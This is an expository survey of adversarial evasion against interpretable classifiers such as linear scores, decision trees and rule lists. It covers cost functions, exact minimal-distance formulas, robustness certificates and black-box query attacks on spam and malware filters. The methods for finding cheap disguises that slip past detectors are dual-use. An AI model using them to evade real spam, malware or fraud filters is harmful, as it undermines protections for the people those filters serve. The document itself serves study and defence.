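# Evading Linear and Polytope-Partitioned Classifiers: Attacks on Interpretable Decision Rules

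## What counts as evading an interpretable rule?

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "legitimate" to an email, or "refuse" or "approve" to a loan application. It uses features, which are properties of the input written as numbers, such as how often a word occurs in the email or how many payments the applicant has missed. A classifier is interpretable if a person can read its whole procedure and apply it by hand. Evasion means changing an input so that it gets a different label, without changing the classifier. Research on evasion began in the early 2000s with spam filters simple enough to read. The geometry of such classifiers still allows exact answers that more complicated models do not.

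Researchers have not agreed on a test of interpretability. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports general agreement that scores, regressions, rules and decision trees are comprehensible when they have few parameters. The limit on parameters matters because nobody can understand a decision tree with a thousand branches.

### Three readable rules and their shapes

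Suppose a lender wants a rule that flags risky applicants for refusal. The lender looks at two features of each applicant: debt as a percentage of yearly income, and the number of payments missed in the past two years.

A weighted score multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

> Score = 1 × debt + 10 × missed payments.
>
> Flag the applicant if the score exceeds 50.

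A linear rule flags an input when w · x > T, where x is the list of feature values, w the list of weights and T the threshold. This is the notation of Lowd and Meek (2005) in *Adversarial Learning*. The gap is the amount by which the weighted sum w · x exceeds T. An applicant with a debt of 40 and three missed payments scores 70 against a threshold of 50, so the gap is 20.

A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each answer determines what comes next:

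> More than two missed payments? If yes, flag.
>
> If no, is debt above 45? If yes, flag; if no, pass.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, and the first rule that applies settles the label:

> If there are no missed payments, pass.
>
> Otherwise, flag if debt is above 30, and pass if it is not.

Each applicant can be plotted as a point, with debt along the bottom and missed payments up the side. The weighted score draws one slanted line from a debt of 50 on the bottom edge to five missed payments on the left edge, and flags everyone beyond it. The tree draws a horizontal line at two missed payments and, only below that line, a vertical line at a debt of 45. Applicants who pass are in the rectangle at the lower left, and those flagged are in the L-shaped area around it. Under the rule list, the passing area is L-shaped, with a strip along the bottom and a column up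 the left side.

All the borders are straight. With three features they become planes, and with more than three they become hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes. A hyperplane divides the space into two half-spaces. The overlap of finitely many half-spaces is a polytope, which has flat sides and is always convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. In general, the region that a tree or rule list of this kind assigns to one label is a single polytope or several put together. An L-shaped region, for example, is not convex but consists of two rectangles.

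Many rules in use are closely related to these. A checklist that raises an alarm when at least N of M items apply is a weighted score in which every weight is one. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) recommends such checklists because they fit within the limits of working memory. RuleFit, described in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), grows small decision trees, turns each path into a rule such as "age above 70 and blood pressure above 140", and takes a weighted sum of the rules. The result still has flat borders, but one patient may trigger several conflicting rules, which makes the prediction harder to trace.

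Banks have a regulatory reason to stay with simple rules. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that highly regulated fields often restrict nonlinear predictors, and that banking supervisors and European data protection law call for explanation and documentation. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) studies readable rules for lending, using public financial benchmark data. In medicine, many risk calculators are simple scores or flowcharts. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) names two established scoring systems: APACHE II, which hospitals use to rate how ill a patient is, and the Public Safety Assessment, which guides judges. Researchers also fit linear rules, known as linear probes, to the internal activations of neural networks.

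People have more reason to evade some of these rules than others. Few people gain by distorting a severity score in intensive care, but every refused borrower has some reason to look for a way to cross the approval threshold. Security filters are built to stop attackers. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists published evasion attacks on detectors of malware, malicious PDF files and harmful Android apps, though not all of those detectors are interpretable.

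### Evasion and poisoning

NIST defines a poisoning attack as one that tampers with training, for example by inserting false examples into the data used to learn the classifier's weights. Evasion happens after deployment and changes only the input. The two need different defences, but the older literature on spam mixes them up. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) uses "poisoning" for both. Its "type I" attacks try to get a message delivered, which is usually evasion, and its "type II" attacks spoil the filter's word statistics so that it blocks legitimate mail.

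His own experiment in that article is strictly poisoning, even though its aim was to get spam delivered. He ran a filter that retrained itself on each of its own classifications, and fed it spam whose body was a single random eight-letter word. Each new word diluted the statistics for the other spam words. The share of real spam that the filter caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%, but the attack needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 through. Evasion usually takes much less effort, because the attacker only has to alter the message he wants delivered.

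### What a change costs

An attacker who could change anything at no cost would simply submit a different input. A spammer could send a birthday greeting, which would pass and sell nothing. The theory therefore needs a cost function, a measure of how much each change hurts the attacker. Lowd and Meek start from the input that the attacker would most like to use, say the email with the best sales pitch, and charge for every departure from it:

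a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵢᵃ is the value of feature i in the preferred input, xᵢ its value in the changed one, and aᵢ the price of moving that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name from an advertisement would carry a high price, and removing most other words a low one. The minimal adversarial cost is then the lowest cost at which any input escapes the flag:

MAC(c, a) = min { a(x) : c(x) = 0 }

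where c(x) = 0 means that classifier c does not flag x.

The cost of evasion depends on the rule, as the refused applicant with a debt of 40 and three missed payments shows. Suppose that lowering debt by one point costs 1 and getting a missed payment off the record costs 15. To pass the weighted score, the applicant must lower it by 20 points, and the lowest-cost way is to cut debt by 20, at a cost of 20. The tree passes the applicant once one missed payment is removed, at a cost of 15, and reducing debt would not help. The rule list passes the applicant once debt falls from 40 to 30, at a cost of 10, half the cost of evading the weighted score. Whether paying down a debt should count as an attack is a separate question, since an applicant who really does so may be a better risk.

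An attack's cost is often defined as a distance between the original input and the changed one. If an attacker moves one feature by 3 and another by 4, the l1 distance is 7, the sum of the changes. The l2 distance is 5, the length of the straight line between the two points. The l-infinity distance is 4, the largest single change. Lowd and Meek's cost function is an l1 distance with a weight on each feature, and it suits a spammer who loses a little with every added word. An l-infinity cost suits an attacker who can change every feature at once, but each only slightly. For a linear rule, each distance has its own short formula for how far an input is from the decision boundary.

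If a classifier has more than two labels, a definition of evasion must also state the attacker's goal. A targeted attack must reach one chosen label, while an untargeted attack only has to change the current one. If a triage rule rates someone "medium" and they want "low", a change to "high" doesn't help them. With only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) uses "targeted" differently, for attacks on a specific set of inputs, and has another name for the choice of label.

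### What the attacker knows

An attacker who has the full rule can calculate the minimal adversarial cost without querying the classifier. NIST calls this the white-box case and justifies studying it as a test against the worst possible adversary. This is the ordinary case for a scorecard printed in a medical journal, but a bank may use a readable scorecard and keep it secret.

In the black-box case, at the other extreme, an attacker can submit inputs but cannot see the rule. If the classifier returns only a label, each submission is a membership query. A spammer with an account at the target email provider can make these queries by sending test messages to that account. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the rule, such as which features it uses but not their weights.

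Explanations can also leak information. A counterfactual explanation gives a refused applicant the smallest change that would have altered the decision, such as "with a debt of 20 you would have been approved". Otto and colleagues define it as the point with the opposite label that minimises some chosen distance from the applicant. An attacker trying to evade the classifier solves the same problem, so the lender is doing the attacker's calculation. If the lender's distance matches how hard each change is for the applicant, the explanation already gives the easiest evasion.

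Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows what task the classifier performs and must have some idea of which changes will affect it. Their example is a malware detector that analyzes what a program does when it runs. Adding code that never runs has no effect on such a detector, however many queries the attacker makes.

### How spammers found the problem first

*The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004) reports that Bayesian filters had become the standard defence against spam by January 2004. The common kind, naive Bayes, is a linear rule. It takes the logarithm of the ratio of each word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, then adds up these logarithms for the words in an email. Words typical of spam therefore get positive weights, and words typical of legitimate mail get negative ones. An email full of spam words can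 get past the filter if it also contains enough words typical of legitimate mail, anywhere in the message.

Spammers were trying this by January 2003, when *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) showed spam with white words on a white background, and one message with a whole news report on the Iraq weapons inspections hidden from the recipient inside a fake formatting tag. In *So Far, So Good*, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) was not worried. His filter still caught over 99.7% of spam, and most randomly chosen words had no effect because they had never occurred in his mail. He had also argued that the truly innocent words, such as the names of a recipient's friends, differ from person to person, and that spammers could not find them out.

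Graham-Cumming tested this at a conference at MIT in 2004, against POPFile, a filter he had written himself. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then gave the attacker feedback by including a remote image in each message that reported back if the message arrived. A second Bayesian program was trained on which added words had been in the successful messages. After 10,000 messages to a single user, it had found a small set of words that would get spam past the filter. He called the attack impractical, and switching off remote images defeats it. But in a forum post that February, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported an easier way to find such words. He collected uncommon words that appeared near his email address on the web, and his filter rated about 40% of them as purely innocent. Graham was therefore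 right that random words rarely work, but too confident that the effective words would stay secret.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues published the formal theory the same year, in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). They treated filtering as a game in which each side has costs and gains, and the spammer alters a message only if the lowest-cost change that gets it past the filter costs less than delivery is worth. They tested a naive Bayes filter on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the spammer had full knowledge of the filter and could add up to 20 words to each message. A second filter, built to anticipate this strategy, missed only 93, but its designer had to know the spammer's costs.

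In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* dropped the assumption of full knowledge. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages and estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them. Common English words worked, but the attacker needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them. Fewer than 150 were needed if the attacker used words common in ordinary English but rare in spam, and picked the right body of text for comparison. An attacker who could send test messages to the filter needed about 30.

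These filters are obsolete, but any linear rule has the same additive weakness. Researchers documented it a decade before similar attacks on image-recognition neural networks made the subject famous. Biggio and Roli call the 2004 and 2005 spam attacks the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers.

### What the model takes for granted

The exact results on evasion rest on assumptions that hold better in some settings than in others.

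We assume the rule stays fixed while the attacker works. Real filters get new training data, and Lowd and Meek found in preliminary tests that frequent retraining made their attacks less effective. Retraining does not necessarily stop evasion for good, however. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides move repeatedly, the innocent words that spammers used stopped being useful after retraining, so the spammers dropped them, and the words then became useful again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

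Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker knows the features and can set them at will, which they call "an idealization". Adding a word to an email is easy, but it may be hard to tell which edit to a program file produces a given set of feature values, and some combinations may not correspond to any working program.

A formula can express how much a spammer loses by changing a message. For added words, a simple count is plausible. The loss from rewriting the pitch is harder to measure. Graham doubted that anyone could sell a mortgage by email without the words "mortgage", "lenders" or "refinance", and suspected that milder language would lose the customers who respond to spam. A formula that counts one unit per changed word misses those lost sales.

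Attackers also do not need to find the minimal-cost change. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and identified 100 as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. The minimal adversarial cost is therefore only a lower bound, and changes with a much higher cost can still evade detection.

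## How far must an input move to cross one linear boundary?

To evade a linear rule, an attacker has to lower the input's weighted sum by at least the gap. If the attacker can change every feature freely, the minimal adversarial cost is a single division:

> minimal adversarial cost = gap ÷ dual norm of the weights

The dual norm measures the size of the weights, and each cost function has its own. It is the largest absolute weight for an l1 cost, the square root of the sum of the squared weights for an l2 cost, and the sum of the absolute weights for an l-infinity cost.

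Suppose a rule has feature weights (2, −2, 4, 1) and an input has a gap of 10. To close the gap, the attacker raises feature 2, because its weight is negative, and lowers the other three.

| Cost function | Dual norm | Minimal cost | Best change to the four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (0, 0, −2.5, 0) |
| l2 | √(4 + 4 + 16 + 1) = 5 | 10/5 = 2 | (−0.8, +0.8, −1.6, −0.4) |
| l-infinity | 2 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 9 | 10/9 ≈ 1.11 | (−1.11, +1.11, −1.11, −1.11) |

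Each of these changes lowers the weighted sum by exactly 10 and puts the input on the boundary, which is enough to evade the rule because it flags only sums above the threshold. The three norms measure the size of a change differently, so the l-infinity attacker's 1.11 can't be compared directly with the l1 attacker's 2.5. The l-infinity change moves four features by 1.11 each, so its size under the l1 norm is 4.44.

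The distance formula is older than the research on evasion. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, gave an explicit expression for the point on a plane nearest to a given point under any norm. He wanted to fit a plane between two sets of points. According to Audet, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation*, the formula was already known in other settings, but Mangasarian appears to have been the first to use it for linear classification.

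### Why no change can cost less

Let δ be the list of changes to the features. If the changed input evades the rule, then w · (x + δ) ≤ T, so w · δ must be −gap or lower. Hölder's inequality limits how large w · δ can be:

> |w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here ‖δ‖_p is the attacker's cost under the distance lp, and ‖w‖_q is the dual norm. If p is 1, q is infinity, and the other way round; if p is 2, so is q. Putting the two facts together gives

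> gap ≤ |w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, and therefore ‖δ‖_p ≥ gap / ‖w‖_q

In the example, one unit of change to any feature lowers the sum by at most 4, so an l1 attacker needs a total change of at least 2.5 units. If no feature moves by more than ε, the sum falls by at most 9ε, so an l-infinity attacker needs ε to be at least 10/9. For an l2 attacker, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, in the direction opposite to the weight vector w. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states this as a lemma, with the change −(gap / ‖w‖₂²) × w.

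The changes in the table reach these lower bounds, which completes the proof. For any distance lp with p above 1, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the best change and credits it to a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis. In the notation used here, it is

> δᵢ = −gap × sign(wᵢ) × |wᵢ|^(q−1) / (‖w‖_q)^q

The exponent q − 1 controls how the attacker divides the change among the features. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and nearly all the change goes to the feature with the largest weight. At p = 2 the exponent is 1, and each feature moves in proportion to its weight. When p is infinite the exponent is 0, so every feature moves by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its weight. The fast gradient sign method, an attack on neural networks, changes inputs in the same way.

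The realistic way to measure distance depends on the kind of input. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, use l1 for text and l2 for images, where small changes to many pixels may be preferable to large changes to a few. When they altered handwritten nines so that a linear classifier would classify them as eights, the l2 attack slightly blurred the digit and the l1 attack left scattered specks.

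A linear classifier with more than two labels usually computes one weighted sum per label and picks the highest. The boundary between two labels is also linear, and its weights are the differences between the two labels' weights. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, apply the formula to each rival label and take the smallest result, which is the distance for an untargeted attack. The label with the second-highest sum is not always the nearest. Suppose a triage rule rates a patient "medium", with a lead of 6 over "low" and 10 over "high". If the differences in weights have an l2 norm of 2 for "low" and 5 for "high", then "low" is 6/2 = 3 away and "high" is only 10/5 = 2 away. In a targeted attack, the chosen label must have a higher sum than every other label, so the attacker must move the input into a polytope.

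A formula gives the exact smallest input change that crosses a linear boundary, but most other classifiers have no such formula. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) explains that researchers normally search step by step for the smallest harmful change to a neural network's input, and that the result is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

### Limits on the attacker's changes

The formula lets every feature move in either direction, by any amount and at the same price. Real attackers have less freedom.

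Suppose first that feature 3 can fall by only 2. The l1 attacker lowers it by the full 2, which reduces the sum by 8, and must use other features to reduce the sum by the remaining 2. Features 1 and 2 have the next-largest weights, and moving either of them by 1 is enough. The l1 distance rises from 2.5 to 3. The other two attackers are unaffected because they move feature 3 by at most 1.6.

If feature 3 can fall by only 1, all three minimum distances increase. The l1 distance rises to 4, and the l-infinity distance rises from 1.11 to 1.2. The l2 attacker must lower feature 3 by its full limit and divide the rest of the gap among the other features in proportion to their weights, which raises the distance from 2 to about 2.24. Keeping the old solution and only capping the change to feature 3 would lower the sum by 7.6, too little to cross the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko proved that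 computing the exact answer for all three distances takes hardly any longer than sorting the features. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) use this exact calculation inside an attack on neural networks and point out that an earlier attack, DeepFool, only caps the changes at the limits.

Limits of this kind explain the specks on the handwritten digits. Without them, an l1 attacker would change only the most useful pixel. But a pixel cannot get darker than black or lighter than white, so the attacker has to move on to the next most useful one.

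Evasion can also be impossible when features can move only so far. If each of the four features can move by at most 1, the sum can fall by no more than 9, which is less than the 10 needed. Croce and Hein describe a general test that sets every feature with a positive weight to its lowest allowed value and every feature with a negative weight to its highest. If the rule still flags that input, no permitted change will evade it.

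Some features can move in only one direction. Demontis and colleagues studied a detector of malicious PDF files that counts how often each of 114 keywords occurs. An attacker can easily add keywords to a file, but removing them may break it. If the features in the example can only increase, feature 2 is the only one that helps. The attacker has to raise it by 5, and since nothing else moves, all three distances are 5. That is twice the unrestricted l1 distance and four and a half times the unrestricted l-infinity distance. In general, if the attacker can only add, the dual norm includes only the negative weights, so additions cannot evade a rule that has none.

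The cost per unit of change may also differ between features, as in the weighted l1 cost function from the spam example, where feature i has unit cost aᵢ. Lowd and Meek observed that the attacker then needs to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost, |wᵢ| / aᵢ, because any other feature gives a smaller reduction for the same cost. If the unit costs in the example are (1, 2, 4, 1), the ratios are 2, 1, 1 and 1. The attacker lowers feature 1 by 5 at a cost of 5, whereas using feature 3, which has the largest weight, would cost 10. If feature 1 can fall by only 3, that change costs 3 and the remaining reduction costs 4 using any of the other features, for a total of 7.

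For the same reason, the refused loan applicant did best by cutting debt, which had a weight-to-price ratio of 1, compared with 10/15 for a missed payment.

The l2 and l-infinity formulas also account for prices by dividing each weight by its feature's price before taking the dual norm. Changing a feature's units rescales its weight too, so it affects the distance in the same way. If a lender records debt in thousands of dollars instead of single dollars, the weight becomes a thousand times larger, and an unweighted distance treats a change of a thousand dollars as one unit. This changes the calculated distance to the boundary even though the decision rule is the same.

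### Yes/no features

Many security classifiers use binary features, which record only whether something is present. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, write that these features are typical of spam filtering, where each usually stands for a word, and that the best detectors of malicious PDF files often rely on them too. An attacker can only flip a binary feature or leave it alone, not move it by 0.8. According to *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020), a spammer can switch features on, and can also switch them off by misspelling suspicious words, such as writing "cheap" as "che4p".

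With yes/no features, the l1 distance is the number of flips and the l2 distance is its square root, so minimizing either one gives the input with the fewest flips. The l-infinity distance is useless here. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) notes that its minimum is always 1, since flipping one feature gives the same distance as flipping all of them.

If all flips count equally, the attacker ranks them by how much each lowers the sum and works down the list until the gap is closed. No smaller set of flips can close the gap, because any k flips lower the sum by at most as much as the k most helpful ones. Take an email with features (1, 0, 1, 1), the same weights (2, −2, 4, 1) and a threshold of 2. Its weighted sum is 7, so its gap is 5. Flipping each feature would lower the sum by 2, 2, 4 and 1, respectively. The attacker flips feature 3 first, which leaves a gap of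 1, and any other flip closes it, so the minimum is two flips. The division formula gives 5/4 = 1.25, which is too low because the attacker can't make a fraction of a flip.

The problem is harder when some flips take more effort than others. Suppose the four flips take 3, 5, 7 and 2 units of effort. An attacker who always picks the flip with the largest effect per unit of effort would flip feature 1 and then feature 3, for a total of 10. But flipping features 3 and 4 lowers the sum by exactly 5 and takes only 9. The attacker's rule fails here because it lowers the sum more than necessary. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing whole items, each with its own size and value, to meet a target.

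Dalvi and colleagues proved that finding the lowest-cost change is NP-hard in this case, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. In practice, this gives the defender little protection. Dalvi and colleagues rounded each feature's effect to a whole number of small steps, then built a table, one feature at a time, of the lowest cost of reducing the sum by 1 step, 2 steps and so on. The work grows in proportion to the number of steps in the gap and the number of possible feature values. Finer steps bring the answer as close to the true minimum as the attacker wants. For a scorecard with small whole-number weights, no rounding is needed and the answer is exact.

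They also found a way to skip the calculation for some messages. Dividing the gap by the highest ratio of effect to cost for any single flip gives a lower bound on the total cost of closing the gap. If that bound is more than delivery is worth, the spammer can stop there.

### The same formula as a certificate

A certificate is a proof that no change below a stated size alters an input's label. Hölder's inequality provides one because it covers every change, not only those an attack has tried. In the example with four freely adjustable features, no change with an l2 length below 2 gets the input past the rule, but a change of exactly 2 does, so 2 is the largest bound the defender can prove.

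It is also easy to compute. The dual norm is the same for every input, so the defender calculates it once and then needs only each input's weighted sum. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) suggests reporting the share of test inputs that have a certificate at each size of change, which makes it possible to compare two classifiers without choosing an attack. Within a single rule, the inputs with the smallest gaps are the easiest to move across the boundary under all three distances. The dual norm also matters across rules, so designers have a reason to consider evasion when they choose the weights.

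Some linear rules work on features that are weighted sums of the raw inputs, as in the classifiers that Steunou and colleagues analyse. The attacker changes the raw inputs, so the defender has to multiply the two sets of weights and take the dual norm of the result.

Limits on the attacker can raise the minimum distance but never lower it. The simple formula therefore remains a valid certificate when features are bounded or can move in only one direction, though it may be too cautious. In the example where the attacker could only add features, it guaranteed an l1 distance of 2.5, while the true minimum was 5. A defender can claim the higher figure only if the attacker really faces those limits. If someone finds a way to remove keywords from a PDF file without breaking it, the guarantee of 5 is false, but the guarantee of 2.5 still holds.

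The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) looked for inputs that changed the label although their computed distance was within the certified one. The researchers moved each input against the weights by the certified distance, then tried slightly different roundings of that change. This succeeded for up to 23% of the images they tested on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and for more than half of the inputs on linear classifiers with random weights. The success rates were lower, but not zero, when they also ruled out rounding errors in measuring the change. They recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value each result could have. Subtracting a small safety margin from the certified distance is unreliable, because the error depends on the model and the data.

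Rounding errors seem to pose little practical danger for ordinary models. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) found false certificates in normally trained neural networks only for input changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter. It also found them for changes of ordinary size, but in a network that had been tampered with by adding huge constants that cancel out in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors. A short scorecard with whole-number points and features largely avoids the problem, since computers add and multiply small whole numbers exactly.

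## Can an attacker find a cheap disguise without seeing the rule?

Many attackers do not know a classifier's weights and can only submit inputs and see the resulting labels. Against a linear rule, that is usually enough to find a disguise (a changed input that passes and still serves the attacker's purpose) at close to the minimal adversarial cost. If the classifier's owner also explains its decisions, a single explanation can reveal the whole rule.

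Lowd and Meek define the problem in *Adversarial Learning*. The attacker starts with a preferred input that the rule flags, an input that passes, and a cost function, and can query the rule on any other input. The attacker must find a passing input whose cost is within a fixed factor of the minimum. The number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features and in the number of digits needed to write down the rule and the two starting inputs. This excludes searches that double in length with every added feature.

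Finding a good disguise can be much easier than copying the classifier. A copy has to label most of the inputs that occur in practice correctly, while an attacker needs only one good disguise and can be wrong about other inputs.

### Measuring the weights one feature at a time

Suppose the earlier rule with weights (2, −2, 4, 1) has a threshold of 20. The attacker wants to use the input (5, 0, 4, 4), which has a weighted sum of 30 and therefore a gap of 10. They know that (1, 3, 2, 2) passes, but they don't know the weights or the threshold.

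The attacker starts by turning the flagged input into the passing one, one feature at a time, and checks the label after each step. The rule still flags (1, 0, 4, 4) but passes (1, 3, 4, 4). These two inputs differ only in feature 2, and raising it got the input through, so its weight must be negative. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness. Finding one takes no more queries than there are features.

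The attacker then runs a binary search between the two inputs, halving the interval from 0 to 3 for feature 2 until it reaches the boundary near (1, 1, 4, 4). Raising feature 2 by one more unit gives (1, 2, 4, 4). This input's score is below the threshold by the amount that one unit of feature 2 changes the score, and the attacker uses that amount as a unit of measurement.

From there the attacker raises each of the other features separately until the label changes. This happens once feature 1 has risen by 1, feature 3 by 0.5, or feature 4 by 2. Feature 3 therefore has twice the weight of feature 1, and feature 4 has half. The attacker gets the weights (1, −1, 2, 0.5), which are the true weights divided by two. The scale doesn't matter, because multiplying the weights and the threshold by the same positive number leaves every label unchanged.

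Each line search doubles the change until the label flips, then repeatedly halves the interval to narrow down where the flip occurs. Ten extra queries per feature make the estimate about a thousand times more precise. The search would never end for a feature with zero weight, so the attacker first tries one very large change in each direction and drops the feature if the label doesn't flip. The size of that test depends on the penalties the attacker assigns to changing each feature. A feature whose weight is too small to flip the label in this test could not have the best ratio of weight to penalty.

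Finally, the attacker returns to the preferred input and changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to penalty per unit of change. If all penalties are equal, this is feature 3, and the input passes once feature 3 has fallen by 2.5, which is the l1 minimum from the division formula. Lowd and Meek proved that the method gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum for any weighted l1 penalty and any ε > 0 the attacker chooses. The same queries also reveal the relative weights and a point on the boundary, which the attacker can use to estimate the best l2 and l-infinity changes.

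### Yes/no features

An attacker can't use a line search on yes/no features. Flipping one feature usually doesn't change the label, and a feature with a small weight may affect the label only in a few rare combinations. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given feature ever affects the label is NP-complete, so here too no known method is fast in every case.

The proof uses a scorecard with whole-number weights, a whole-number threshold and one additional feature worth half a point. That half point changes the label only if the other points add up to exactly the threshold. To find out whether the feature matters, the attacker would have to determine whether some of the weights add up to the threshold. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

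The attacker can do well without knowing which features matter. Lowd and Meek start from the passing input and list its differences from the preferred one. They undo any unnecessary changes, then try to replace two changes with a single new one. They repeat both steps until neither works.

Suppose the attacker's preferred email has features (1, 0, 1, 1), the threshold is 2, and the attacker knows that (0, 1, 1, 0) passes. The two emails differ in features 1, 2 and 4, and flipping these lowers the sum by 2, 2 and 1, exactly the 5 needed. Undoing any one of these flips would get the email flagged again. But the attacker can undo the flips of features 1 and 2 and flip feature 3 instead, which lowers the sum by 4. The resulting email, (1, 0, 0, 0), passes with only features 3 and 4 flipped. This is the minimum, because no single flip lowers the sum by 5.

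If every change counts equally, the attacker's final list is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. To see why, suppose the shortest list has m changes and the attacker's has more than 2m, and ignore any changes the two lists share. The m changes close the gap, so the best of them closes at least 1/m of it. Leaving out any one change from the attacker's list would leave part of the gap open. The remaining changes still contain m separate pairs, so the weakest pair closes less than 1/m of the gap. Replacing that pair with the best change from the shorter list would keep the input passing, so the attacker's search could not have stopped yet.

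The search can still stop too early. For example, if the gap is 6, the attacker might close it with three changes that each lower the sum by 2, while two unused changes would each lower it by 3. Replacing two of the current changes with one unused change lowers the sum by only 5, so the attacker keeps all three, even though the two unused changes would be enough. The guarantee also doesn't hold when some changes are worse for the attacker than others.

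### The test on spam filters

Lowd and Meek tried this search in 2005 on two linear spam filters, a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. They trained both on the 500,000 Hotmail messages from their work on good words, using about 290,000 yes/no features, and set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate test mail. The simulated spammer could add or remove words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. They ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list, starting each run with one spam message and one legitimate message.

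| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median ratio to the optimum | Median queries | Most queries in a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
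| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The disguises were much closer to the optimum than the proof guarantees. The worst successful run changed 1.5 times as many words as necessary. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because more of its weights were large, so a few words had a big effect.

These figures exclude failed runs. In 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy, the spammer never found a first pair of messages that differed in one feature and got different labels. Lowd and Meek allowed changes only to words in the message body at this stage, and in these runs other features, such as words in the subject line, had too much influence. They expected a real spammer to get around this by editing the subject line or starting from another pair of messages, but did not test it.

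The number of queries is a more serious obstacle. A spammer would have to send thousands of test messages, and nearly 6.5 million in the worst run. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse. The good-word attacks showed that knowledge of English considerably reduces the number of queries needed.

### Evasion without reconstruction

For continuous features, Lowd and Meek's attacker reconstructs the rule before evading it. This does not work for more complicated shapes, because the number of queries needed to reconstruct an unknown convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues showed in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) that an attacker can search for a disguise directly, without reconstructing the region. They gave fuller results in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010;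 journal version 2012).

Their methods work on any two-label classifier whose flagged region or passing region is convex. Both regions of a linear rule are half-spaces, so both are convex. A rule that flags only the inputs that meet several linear conditions at once has a convex polytope as its flagged region. Some anomaly detectors pass whatever lies inside a sphere and flag the rest, so their passing region is convex.

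Suppose first that the flagged region is convex and the attacker has an l1 cost. In a multi-line search, the attacker picks a cost limit C and tests two inputs for each feature, one that raises only that feature as far as C allows and one that lowers it as far. With D features, this takes 2D queries. If the rule flags all 2D inputs, it must also flag every other input within the limit, because each is a weighted average of those 2D inputs. The minimum cost of evasion is then at least C. If any of the 2D inputs passes, the minimum is at most C.

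The attacker can then narrow down the minimum budget by binary search. Suppose the attacker of the four-feature rule already knows that the minimum lies between 1 and 4. At a budget of 2, the rule flags all eight inputs, since even lowering feature 3 by 2 reduces the sum by only 8. The next budget is 2.83, the geometric mean of 2 and 4, and at this budget the rule no longer flags the input with feature 3 lowered. The attacker can drop any direction in which a change of 2.83 is still flagged, because a smaller change in that direction would be flagged too. The remaining steps narrow the range around the minimum, 2.5.

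Such a search takes at most 2DL queries, where D is the number of features and L is the number of budgets tested. If the minimum may lie anywhere between 1 and 1,024 and the attacker wants to get within 1% of it, L is 10. For a rule with 100 features, the search then takes at most 2,000 queries.

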